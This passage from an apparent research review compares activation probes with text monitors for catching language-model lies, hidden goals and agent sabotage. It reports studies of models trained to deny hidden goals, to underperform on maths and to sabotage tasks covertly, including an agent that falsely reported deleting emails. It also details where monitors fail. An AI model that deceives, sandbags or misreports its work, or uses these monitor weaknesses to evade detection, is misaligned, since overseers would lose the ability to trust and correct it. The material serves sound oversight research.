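A score of 0.5 means the detector flags lies no more often than honest answers. The table gives median scores. The results for prompted lies come from the same Qwen models before the special training.

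| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 linear probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Log-probability classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The 2025 probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 means, by the formula, that it flagged trained lies only four percentage points more often than honest answers. The difference was 30 points for the "did you lie?" probe.

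The judge did much better on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had selected these lies by checking that the hidden belief appeared in the reasoning, which the judge reads. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge would detect lies by models that keep such beliefs out of their reasoning or write no reasoning. On prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, which does not reason before it answers, the judge scored 0.53, close to chance.

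Another experiment helps to explain the drop. The researchers instructed an ordinary Qwen model to hide a belief about the user's gender, rather than training a model to do so. The 2025 probe still performed at chance, so it failed on this kind of lie whether the model was trained or instructed to tell it. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training caused its weaker results on the trained models.

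On prompted lies, all four detectors tended to do better with more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The trend is encouraging, but nobody has shown that it holds for trained lies. The model organisms were also a fairly easy test, because Cooney and colleagues did not train them to evade the detectors.

### Different kinds of deception

The 2025 probe's failure on a new kind of lie fits the findings of Natarajan and colleagues. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, varying the pair of instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while each of the other three explained less than 3%. On Llama 3.3 70B, it explained 71.0%.

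They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, evasion and concealment, and trained a probe for each. Across ten test datasets, the probe trained with the standard 2025 instructions had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, which they chose using separate validation data, reached 0.721. When they picked the best specialised probe for each dataset, the mean rose to 0.797.

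The averages hide large differences between datasets. The standard probe's AUROC was 0.984 on one dataset and 0.374, worse than chance, on another. The second dataset puts models under pressure to lie about facts they know. In one example, the model plays a spokesperson for an aircraft manufacturer and is instructed to protect the company's reputation. It answers a question truthfully, but the probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify true answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues' finding that many probes partly track compliance with instructions is consistent with this explanation.

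The figure of 0.797 is an upper limit, because the researchers chose each probe after seeing how all of them had performed on the same data. To test whether these choices were better than chance, they split each dataset in half and picked the best probe on one half. That probe also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. Knowing the kind of deception in advance helped, but not reliably. On new datasets generated for each kind, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only eight.

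Probes trained on examples from the test datasets had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate honest from deceptive answers in those nine datasets, although the probes may have relied on quirks of each one. It is harder to train a probe that still works on deception unlike its training examples.

Natarajan and colleagues recommend that developers decide which kinds of deception worry them most and train probes for those, perhaps running several together. Running several probes adds false alarms, which is a problem when review time is short. A developer who ran all 16 probes, each with a 1% false-positive rate, and reviewed every transcript that any of them flagged would review about 15% of harmless transcripts if the probes' errors were independent. The real figure would be lower because many of the probes gave similar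 scores, but that overlap also means each added probe catches fewer new cases.

### Training on many kinds of falsehood

The alternative is to train one probe on far more varied examples. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a dataset of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. They avoid most of the difficulty of verifying beliefs by training on contextual falsehoods, which are statements that contradict something already established in the conversation. For example, if a tool has just returned an error and the model reports success, a reader can tell that the report is false without studying the model's training.

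About three-quarters of FIBS comes from existing datasets with a follow-up question added, such as "Did you answer accurately?" Both the original answer and the reply to the follow-up can be honest or deceptive, so the data include all four combinations. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. However, most of the situations are artificial, and only 5.5% of the transcripts include any reasoning.

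They trained four probe designs, each of which reads activations from six layers. The simplest averages the scores of six linear probes, one per layer, and the second replaces each linear probe with a small neural network. The other two combine information across layers and across many tokens. Early-fusion covariance (EFC) measures how activations vary together over the text, and the axial probe is a small transformer, the type of network that language models use. For a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, the linear design has about 31,000 parameters and the axial probe has 7.6 million.

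To score a transcript, the researchers usually add a follow-up question and run the probe twice, once with "Yes" as the model's reply and once with "No". The final score is the difference between the two probe scores, so anything in the conversation that raises both equally, such as an unusual topic, cancels out.

The first tests of the probes used agents, models that use tools to complete tasks over many steps. Every agent had an ordinary task and, in some runs, instructions to carry out a hidden side task as well. Another model judged when the side task began, and every step from then on counted as harmful. The strongest probes reached AUROCs of 98.7% on the SHADE-Arena task set and 98.0% on the BashArena task set, slightly higher than the best text monitors that saw only the agents' actions. Performance on SHADE-Arena was still improving as the training data grew from 3,000 transcripts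 to about 153,000.

These agents were following instructions, so the results concern prompted sabotage. On BashArena, a follow-up question about whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for produced too many false alarms in long runs, so the researchers asked specifically about a hidden side task instead. This change raised the AUROC of most probes by 0.03 to 0.12.

Other tests depend on what the model believes. In one, the researchers asked a model an exam question ten times and kept the question only if the answer never changed. They then gave a hint that led the model to change its answer. In Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe distinguished these insincere answers from sincere ones almost perfectly. In another test, Chinese-developed models answered politically sensitive questions, and all the probes had AUROCs of at least 98% on every model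 except the smallest. Leaving out answers that a judge rated as partly true made this test easier.

Hollinsworth and colleagues ran the closest comparison with Cooney and colleagues' study, testing eight model organisms, seven of them from that study. They asked each organism about a hidden goal it had and about goals it did not have, then removed its reasoning from the transcript. The probes' AUROCs were between 90.4% and 99.7% on five organisms, 81% and 83% on the two gender organisms, and 63% on the maths organism.

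Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe may be right about the maths organism, because the organism may not believe it has the hidden goal when asked. When they included an example of the behaviour earlier in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 93%. This explanation is compatible with Cooney and colleagues' finding that the organism reasons about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, since a model might do this while solving a problem but fail to recall it when asked. But a defender of any probe could explain away a missed lie this way, so the argument needs evidence about the model's belief that doesn't depend on the probe, such as the effect of adding the example.

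A much simpler measure also detected falsehoods in the organisms, about as well as the axial probe did. It compares how likely the model is, after the follow-up question, to give the reply that admits the falsehood with how likely it is to give the one that denies it. This self-report measure had a median AUROC of 91.3% across the eight organisms, compared with 90.8% for the axial probe, which has millions of parameters. A model trained to deny falsehoods more consistently might not favour the admission in this way, and tests on these organisms cannot show whether the probe would still work on such a model.

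### Why the two studies disagree

Cooney and colleagues found that probes were near chance on trained lies, while Hollinsworth and colleagues reported AUROCs above 0.90 on four of the seven organisms that both studies used. Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different measures. The 2025 probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.52 but an AUROC of 0.75 on the same lies. It is fairer to compare that 0.75 with the axial probe's median AUROC of 0.91. The gap is still large, but much smaller than the headline results suggest.

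Balanced accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on a threshold. Cooney and colleagues set their thresholds on everyday instructions, then applied them to questions about hidden goals. If these questions lowered a probe's scores for both honest and dishonest answers so much that every score fell below the threshold, the probe would flag nothing and its balanced accuracy would be 0.5. Its AUROC would still be 1 if every lie scored higher than every honest answer.

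Hollinsworth and colleagues set the threshold for each agent test using the harmless steps from that test, which guarantees the stated false-positive rate on that data. A developer would have to set the threshold on past traffic and hope that new traffic looks similar, so the recall figures from these tests are somewhat optimistic. Cooney and colleagues' results show that a threshold can fail badly when the new cases are very different, although a developer who planned to question models about hidden goals could calibrate the threshold on honest answers to similar questions.

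The 2025 probe was also trained on less varied data, with one pair of instructions and a list of simple facts, while the FIBS probes were trained on 28 families of falsehoods. More variety isn't enough by itself, since the 2025 probe's median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81 when Cooney and colleagues retrained it using the broader set of instructions from Natarajan and colleagues. Follow-up questions may matter more. Most FIBS transcripts contain one, and the only probe in Cooney and colleagues' study that was trained on follow-up questions held up best on trained lies.

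The role of probe capacity is less clear. Cooney and colleagues tried both linear probes and small neural networks, but each probe read a single layer. On the agent tasks in SHADE-Arena, Hollinsworth and colleagues' four designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other on most of the larger models, which suggests that the simple designs also gained from the broader data. The exception was Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, where the linear design had an AUROC of 0.89 and the two most elaborate designs had 0.98. The studies differ in data, capacity and scoring, so readers cannot tell from the headline figures which difference mattered most.

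### High AUROC and low recall

A detector can have a high AUROC but low recall at a strict threshold, because AUROC averages recall over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%, and rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of that range. For example, a detector that catches nothing at false-positive rates below 2% and everything at higher rates would have an AUROC of 0.98, but it would be useless at a 1% false-positive rate.

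In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a real probe that came fairly close to this. They gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated applications, such as email and shopping, and added pressures such as a failing tool or a conflicting order from someone in authority. A judge then compared what each agent told the user with the record of what it had done. In one case, an agent ran out of search requests and deleted no emails, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. The share of runs that the judge called deceptive ranged from zero for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

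The researchers trained probes to detect such reports and tested them on runs by Gemini models. The probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught all 37 deceptive runs at a 5% false-positive rate, but 56.8% at a 2% rate and only 18.9% (seven runs) at a 1% rate. These estimates are rough because there were so few deceptive runs. The true recall at the 1% rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 34%.

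The bell curves from the invented example offer a way to judge how unusual this is, because each AUROC on those curves implies a particular recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The table compares the implied recall with the measured recall. For Hollinsworth and colleagues, it uses the EFC probe's results on BashArena.

| Test | AUROC | Measured recall at 1% | Recall implied by bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|
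| Zhang and colleagues, explicit false claims | 0.979 | 19% | 71% |
| Zhang and colleagues, all types of deceptive report | 0.943 | 18% | 46% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.972 | 66% | 65% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, Qwen3.5-397B | 0.980 | 73% | 72% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, Kimi K3 | 0.991 | 92% | 85% |

The bell curves predict the BashArena results fairly well, but greatly overestimate recall in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Two probes with almost the same AUROC, 0.979 and 0.980, caught 19% and 73% of harmful cases. At such a strict threshold, recall depends on the highest-scoring harmless cases, because a few of them can push the threshold above the scores of most harmful cases.

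The rows count recall and false alarms in different units. Hollinsworth and colleagues count both by individual step. Zhang and colleagues count recall by whole run but false alarms by turn. Because runs in their benchmark average 16 turns, a 1% false-alarm rate per turn may mean that more than 1% of honest runs contain a false alarm. Holding the rate to 1% of runs would probably require a stricter threshold and lower recall further.

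The probe in *AgentDecept* also read activations from GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, rather than from the models that wrote the misleading reports. Google does not release Gemini's activations, so the researchers replayed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash. The judge's labels describe what the agents reported, not what they intended. The result is therefore good evidence about the gap between AUROC and recall, but weaker evidence about how well a probe could detect an intention to deceive inside the model that has it.

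For a company with limited time for review, this gap can matter more than most other differences between probes. In the invented example, the text monitor and the probe together missed 12% of the harmful transcripts. If their errors remained independent, a probe with 73% recall at the same false-positive rate would lower that share to about 8%, and one with 19% recall would raise it to 24%.

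## Laboratory comparisons of probes with text monitors, alone and together

A probe might help a company that already runs a text monitor by catching cases the monitor misses, or by catching the same cases at a lower cost. Measuring the probe's recall alone doesn't show which benefit it provides, so researchers have compared probes directly with text monitors.

### Identical text, different beliefs

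Some lies can't be detected from the text alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues built such a case from two model organisms that both deny having the same hidden goal, though only one has it and is lying. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts look alike, so a text monitor that didn't know which model it was reading could only guess. The axial probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995 and caught 94% of the lies at a 3% false-positive rate.

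Because this test compares two different models, the probe might have picked up some other difference between them. The tests on single organisms avoid this problem by using questions about both goals the organism had and goals it lacked, and most of them also produced AUROCs above 0.9.

A probe's result can also depend on which type of user the auditor poses as. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained another model organism to recommend a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, whenever the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer. With free-tier users, it behaved like the original model. At a 2% false-positive rate, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to enterprise customers, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model adopts a different persona with free users, and that this persona may not believe it has the goal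 of promoting Bird Labs. If so, the probe made no mistake, but an auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would have missed that it promotes Bird Labs to enterprise customers.

### Sabotage by agents

When an agent sabotages a task, its actions leave evidence that a text monitor can read. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' agent tests, the text monitors read the user's request and everything the agent had said and done so far, including tool results, then gave the latest step a suspicion score from 0 to 100.

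The best probe's AUROC was only 0.010 higher than the best text monitor's on SHADE-Arena and 0.004 higher on BashArena. The difference in recall at a 1% false-positive rate was much larger. On the largest Qwen agent, the EFC probe's recall of harmful steps was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a text monitor based on Kimi K3. The table compares the EFC probe on BashArena with two other text monitors, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and a second copy of the agent's model.

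| Agent | EFC probe: AUROC, recall | Haiku 5.5: AUROC, recall | Agent's own model: AUROC, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.980, 73% | 0.976, 35% | 0.957, 42% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.972, 66% | 0.967, 51% | 0.866, none |
| Kimi K3 | 0.991, 92% | 0.967, 48% | 0.978, 76% |

On the Qwen agent, the probe and Haiku differ by 0.004 in AUROC and by 38 points in recall. They rank most steps about equally well, but Haiku gives its highest scores to more harmless steps than the probe does.

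Part of the gap comes from how text monitors report their scores. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave the maximum score to, or was blocked from reading, between 4.6% and 11.9% of harmless BashArena steps, depending on the agent. No threshold could then hold its false-positive rate to 1%, so the comparison treats it as never raising an alarm. The same happened to the Nemotron agent's own model, which gave the maximum score to 1.03% of harmless steps. A company with a fixed number of reviews could review a random 97% of those top-scoring steps and lose very little. The missing recall in the table is therefore due more to the strict scoring rule than to the monitor being useless.

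Refusals are a more practical problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused to assess 3,434 of the 21,720 steps that the Qwen agent took in SHADE-Arena. Hollinsworth and colleagues counted each refusal as maximum suspicion, which alone caused false alarms on 4.8% of the harmless steps. A developer who buys monitoring from another company could face the same problem, because requests to inspect suspicious activity can trigger that company's safety filters. A probe on the developer's own model does not pass through those filters.

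The ranking also changes when reviewers can tolerate more false alarms. At a 5% false-positive rate on SHADE-Arena, Haiku flagged 89% of the Nemotron agent's harmful steps, while the best probe flagged 79%. On Kimi K3, GPT-6.1 Sol roughly matched the best probe at a 1% rate and was slightly ahead at 5%, where it flagged 92% of harmful steps and the probe flagged 89%. The best probe kept a large lead over GPT-6.1 Sol only on the Qwen agent, with 94% against 77%.

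The text monitors were also not shown the agent's reasoning or its system prompt, which in the harmful runs contained the instruction to carry out a side task. Hollinsworth and colleagues withheld the reasoning because they expect it to become a less reliable guide to behaviour in future models. But the agent's activations may have reflected the instruction in the system prompt, and on Kimi K3 the probe read those activations with the agent's earlier reasoning still in the conversation. Some of the probes' advantage may therefore come from text that the monitors were not shown. A model that had acquired a harmful aim in training would have no side-task instruction in its prompt.

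Hollinsworth and colleagues also warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic use and call for more research on how to fit probes into a monitoring system. Their comparison shows which detector does better alone, but doesn't measure how many of the text monitors' misses the probes would have caught.

### Text monitors that read the reasoning

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) sent harmful requests to open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They then had text monitors predict from the chain of thought whether the final answer would comply or refuse. The reasoning could be misleading. In one example, a model wrote in its reasoning that a request was illegal and that it should not answer, then gave the instructions anyway.

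A linear probe trained on 100 examples predicted the outcome better than both OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students in computer science. The test used 60 examples and measured performance by F1 score, which combines recall with the share of positive predictions that are correct. Students who had studied the labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't. They appeared, from interviews afterwards, to have relied on superficial cues such as the length of the reasoning.

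In larger tests on one 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's F1 scores were between 69% and 74% on three sets of harmful requests, while the best text monitor on each set scored between 52% and 65%. The probe also had the highest F1 scores on two other models. But when the researchers measured performance across all thresholds, a text classifier did slightly better than the probe on one of those two models and clearly better on the other.

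A probe has an advantage in this task because it reads the state from which the model is about to write its answer. After 20 sentences of reasoning, it could make useful predictions about the safety of an answer that the model would give up to 50 sentences later. But GPT-4.1 is far weaker than current text monitors, so the size of the gap is now mostly outdated. The study also concerns compliance with harmful requests, where the user's aim is visible from the start.

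### Does the original computation matter?

A probe could beat a text monitor because it detects traces of the computation that produced the behaviour, or simply because the model whose activations it reads is good at understanding the transcript. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, published in October 2026, tries to separate these two explanations.

The researchers took stories from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and gave each one to a model twice, once neutrally and once with a hint about the answer the user favoured. They kept only cases in which the model gave the hinted answer after seeing the hint. The monitor then had to judge whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The researchers chose this question because the transcript alone doesn't settle it. Every transcript shows the model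 agreeing with the hint, and only the separate neutral run shows whether the hint changed its answer. In a second task, an agent had to decide whether to accept a proposed code change whose attached notes contained an instruction to accept it. The models wrote no chain of thought in either task.

The monitor was more elaborate than a linear probe. The researchers added a small set of trainable weights to the model and switched them on only after the conversation ended, so the weights could not alter the earlier computation. The monitor could still use all of that computation when answering the question "Would the answer have changed without the hint?" To check that this design could read internal information, the researchers added a random vector to the model's activations in some cases and subtracted it in others. The trained monitors could distinguish the two cases even though the text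 contained no clue.

For the main experiment, the researchers trained separate monitors on the original conversations and on three altered versions:

- The first version paraphrased the user's message.
- The second kept every word but packed the whole conversation into a single user message.
- The third kept the words and the layout but added a system prompt saying that the conversation was a replay.

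Each version changes what the model computes, but every monitor must still predict what happened in the original run. The table gives AUROCs for the forum stories, averaged over five training runs. It also includes two simple comparisons. In one, the model answers the monitoring question without any training. The other is the answer margin, which measures how much more probability the model gave to the hinted answer than to the alternative.

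| What the monitor uses | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversation | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Same words in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Replay with a notice | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Untrained model's own answer | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

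Monitors of the original computation had the highest average score on every model and both tasks, but their lead over the best altered version was at most 0.014. The lead was larger, between 0.01 and 0.04, on the area under the precision–recall curve, which gives more weight to the highest-ranked cases. This could matter to a company that can review only a few cases, although results on the largest Gemma model varied by about 0.04 between training runs.

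The original computation helped more when the paraphrase changed the correct label. The model followed the hint in both wordings, so its answer without the hint must have differed between them. These are probably close decisions, where a small difference in wording could change the answer. Every monitor did worse on these cases, and the AUROC of the answer margin fell by as much as 0.275. The monitors of the original computation still had the highest average on all four models, often with a larger lead than before.

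On Qwen3 14B, the researchers also trained monitors on the neutral runs to predict whether a hint would have changed the answer. The monitor with access to the original computation again did best, so its advantage doesn't depend on the model having responded to a hint.

These results suggest that a developer could store only the text of past conversations, replay them later through the same model, and lose little accuracy. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes already partly rely on this, since they read the Qwen and Nemotron agents' transcripts with the earlier reasoning removed. However, replaying the conversations would use up most of the compute a probe saves.

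A different model reading the text might not do as well, because every altered version still went through the original model. If a harmful aim is stored in a model's weights, replaying a transcript through that model may bring the aim back into its activations. The tests also used questions with two possible answers, and the researchers caution that the strong results from the answer margin may not extend to behaviour over many steps.

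### A probe and a language model in sequence

Kramár and colleagues tested a probe and a text monitor together in their two-threshold cascade for Gemini. The cascade sends a request to a language model only when the probe's score falls between the thresholds. They tried many pairs of thresholds and recorded each pair's cost and error. They measured error as a weighted average of misses and false alarms across several kinds of input.

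The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected had a weighted error of 2.64% on its own, compared with 2.04% for the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two combined made fewer errors than Flash alone when only about 8% of requests went to Flash, and sending Flash more than the best share made the results worse. This suggests that the probe was right about some requests that Flash misjudged. Kramár and colleagues also report a cascade with lower error than Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. That figure probably comes from a different pair of thresholds, since sending 8% of requests to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all if the requests were of similar length.

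Most of these differences are smaller than the measurement uncertainty. The error bars overlap for most settings, and Kramár and colleagues advise caution about the apparent order of the methods. They also drew the cost curves using the test data, so the best point on each curve probably looks slightly better than it would on new requests. The cost saving is much better established than the accuracy gain.

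The averages also hide large differences between kinds of input. The simple probe in the next table averages a linear score over the whole prompt.

| Kind of input | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Share of attacks missed* | | | |
| Short requests | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 99% | 3% | 6% |
| Requests spread over several turns | 63% | 26% | 14% |
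| Requests altered by publicly known methods | 70% | 2% | 9% |
| Requests disguised by another model | 48% | 42% | 21% |
| *Share of harmless inputs flagged* | | | |
| Short coding prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short questions about security | 11% | 7% | 14% |

The simple probe missed nearly every attack in very long prompts because averaging dilutes the evidence. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, 100 suspicious tokens make up only one part in 9,000 of the average. The selected probe computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and takes the highest, so the surrounding text cannot dilute the evidence from a short passage. Training another kind of probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

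The selected probe and Flash have different weaknesses, so combining them could help. The probe missed fewer attacks that were in very long prompts or had been altered by known methods, while Flash missed fewer that developed over several turns or had been disguised by another model. But the cascade doesn't send Flash any request that the probe scores very low, so it can miss disguised requests that Flash might have caught. Flash caught about four in five disguised requests when it was run on all of them. Kramár and colleagues state that their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

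*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system developed by Anthropic. Its probe combines activations from many layers and updates its score as the text arrives, according to Hollinsworth and colleagues, while the Gemini probe uses a single layer and is applied only to user input. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their probes with ones that use every layer. They also describe an earlier cascade by Cunningham and other colleagues that kept most of a language model's accuracy while using little more compute than the probe alone.

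Both systems are meant to stop misuse, so their accuracy figures do not carry over to misalignment. The difficulty with long inputs still applies, because agents' transcripts are often long and averaging over one could hide a short lie, just as it hides a short attack. Setting the two thresholds would be harder for misalignment, because nobody can label hidden aims by reading transcripts. Cybersecurity experts could label many of the attack requests by reading them, which gave Kramár and colleagues a basis for deciding which probe scores to trust.

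The second stage also depends on the language model being able to resolve the uncertain cases. That assumption is reasonable when the user's request states the harm, but doubtful when a model tells a lie that leaves no trace in the text. Cooney and colleagues' judge, for example, did little better than chance on lies by a model that wrote no reasoning. In such cases, a cascade that uses a text monitor to confirm the probe's alarms would dismiss many correct alarms.

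### Detection without correction

*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a probe that finds a direction in a model's activations that goes with false answers can also help correct them, by showing which way to push the activations. The paper studied hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, usually with no sign of an intent to deceive.

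They asked seven small models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, 500 trivia questions and trained a probe to predict which answers were wrong. They then calculated the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers, and added a multiple of it to the activations at one layer just before the model began its answer. They tried six multiples on each model, some positive and some negative. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and multiple.

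The probes were weak, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73. In the five models with at least 410 million parameters, a simpler confidence measure, the probability the model assigned to its own words, detected errors better. Its lead was 0.02 to 0.10 in the paper's table, though the abstract gives a maximum of 0.157. The probes' remaining advantage was that they could give a warning before the model had written anything. However, their signal was significantly stronger before the answer than a few words into it in only two of the seven models, and in only one after a standard correction for multiple tests.

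The failure to correct answers is weaker evidence than it first appears. Roy and colleagues changed only one layer at one position, and they accept that a broader intervention might work. They also mention earlier research that improved a model's accuracy on a set of questions by steering its activations towards truth. A result of exactly zero is odd, because an intervention that changed many answers should have made a few right by luck. The intervention may barely have affected what the models wrote. In addition, no intervention can make a model give a trivia answer it doesn't have, but a lying model does have the true answer and might respond differently.

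A probe that finds a problem may not provide a way to fix it. Developers should therefore test the response to an alarm separately, whether it is steering, trusted editing or human review.

### Showing the score to a reviewer

A probe can also help after the first stage if the person or model reviewing a transcript sees the probe's score. The score might draw attention to a sentence that reads innocently, and passing it on takes almost no extra work. But the reviewer may count the same evidence twice, because the score is often why the transcript was sent for review.

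In the invented example above, one transcript in 2,000 is harmful, and the probe flags 60% of harmful transcripts and 1% of harmless ones. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of harm by 60, so about 2.9% of flagged transcripts are harmful. Suppose a reviewer who knows this figure opens a flagged transcript and multiplies the odds by 60 again because the probe flagged it. The reviewer has counted the same flag twice and now puts the chance of harm at about 64%.

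The exact score contains new information, but it should replace the alarm in the calculation, not be added to it. On the bell curves used earlier, a score just above the threshold multiplies the original odds by about 15, which makes the chance of harm 0.7%. A score three standard deviations above the harmless average multiplies the original odds by about 82, which makes the chance 4.0%. So a reviewer who learns that a flagged transcript barely passed the threshold should become less suspicious, even though its score is high compared with ordinary traffic.

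Double counting can also occur when the probe was not used to choose the transcript. If the probe and the text monitor both react to the same feature, such as a mention of passwords, their two alarms provide less evidence than two independent ones. If the text monitor receives the probe's score before the transcript, the score may also bias its interpretation of ambiguous passages, and its output would then look like a separate judgement when it is partly based on the probe.

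Developers can reduce these risks by having the text monitor record its own score before it sees the probe's. They can then fit a simple statistical rule to labelled transcripts to combine the two scores and estimate how much the second adds to the first. Or they can show reviewers only which sentences scored higher or lower than the rest of the transcript, so reviewers know where to look without being told again the overall score that led to the review.

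The most direct way to evaluate such a probe is to give the same reviewer the same transcripts with and without the probe's output. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim made an early attempt at this in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (2025), judging probes by how much they improved a text monitor. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite it among the studies in which probes did at least as well as text monitors, but describe the results of direct comparisons as mixed. They point to *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, in which tools that read a model's internals did not help an AI agent audit other models.

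## Shared failures: probability models and measurements

The invented example assumed that a text monitor with a 30% miss rate and a probe with a 40% miss rate err independently, so 12% of harmful transcripts get past both. If the transcripts that the monitor misses are also harder than average for the probe to catch, more than 12% get past both, and the probe adds less than the earlier tables suggest.

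### Calculating the joint miss rate

Statisticians measure this overlap with the phi coefficient (φ), the ordinary correlation between two yes/no outcomes. Here the outcomes are whether the monitor misses a harmful transcript and whether the probe misses it. If the miss rates are m₁ and m₂, then

joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

The first term is the joint miss rate if the misses are independent. The second is their covariance, which equals the correlation times the product of the two standard deviations. For yes/no outcomes, the covariance is the rate at which both happen minus the product of their separate rates, and an outcome with rate m has a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)). With miss rates of 30% and 40%, each 0.1 of correlation adds about 2.2 percentage points to the joint miss rate.

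| φ | Joint miss rate | Share of the monitor's misses that the probe also misses | Harmful transcripts, out of 50, that only the probe flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.53 | 0% | 0% | 15 |
| 0 | 12% | 40% | 9 |
| 0.25 | 18% | 59% | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 77% | 3.4 |
| 0.80 | 30% | 100% | 0 |

The joint miss rate cannot exceed 30%, because two detectors cannot both miss more transcripts than the better one misses alone. At that limit, the probe misses everything the monitor misses, so it adds nothing. φ is still only 0.80, because it can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. One detector can therefore be completely redundant even when the correlation is well below 1. In general, the joint miss rate lies between the larger of zero and m₁ + m₂ − 1 and the smaller of m₁ and m₂.

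These limits help when a study reports only each detector's recall. On BashArena runs by the largest Qwen agent, the EFC probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained missed 27% of harmful steps and Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 65%, each at a 1% false-positive rate. Independence would imply that both missed 18% of harmful steps, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 27%. Adding the probe to Haiku would therefore catch at least another 38% of all harmful steps, which is a large gain. Adding Haiku to the probe might not catch any more.

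Researchers have to calculate the correlation from harmful cases alone. In the invented example, both detectors err more often on harmful transcripts (30% and 40%) than on harmless ones (1%). If a researcher mixed equal numbers of harmful and harmless transcripts and correlated all the errors, φ would be 0.19, even though the detectors' errors are independent within each group.

False alarms can also overlap. If the two detectors' false alarms had a correlation of 0.1, the number of harmless transcripts that set off both would rise from 10 to 109. If the detectors' results on harmful transcripts stayed the same, the share of double alarms that are genuine would fall from 68% to about 16%. Reviewers should still start with the transcripts that set off both detectors.

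### Why detectors built separately miss the same cases

Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions and using the output most versions agreed on. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models how such versions fail together. Its key idea is that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a version fails on input x, if someone picks the version at random from all those that programmers might have written. Eckhardt and Lee called this function the intensity of coincident errors.

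Two teams that never communicate will both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

joint failure rate = m² + Var(θ)

where m is the average failure rate and Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if every input is equally hard. So separately written versions will, on average, fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the teams share no code and never speak. In the extreme case, every version fails on exactly the same inputs and a second version gains nothing.

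Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to versions that teams build by deliberately different methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty function, and

joint failure rate = m_A × m_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods and negative if the inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other. Littlewood points out in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that two different methods can therefore, in theory, fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. On average, this covariance equals the second term of the joint-miss formula, so φ measures how far the same inputs are hard for both detectors.

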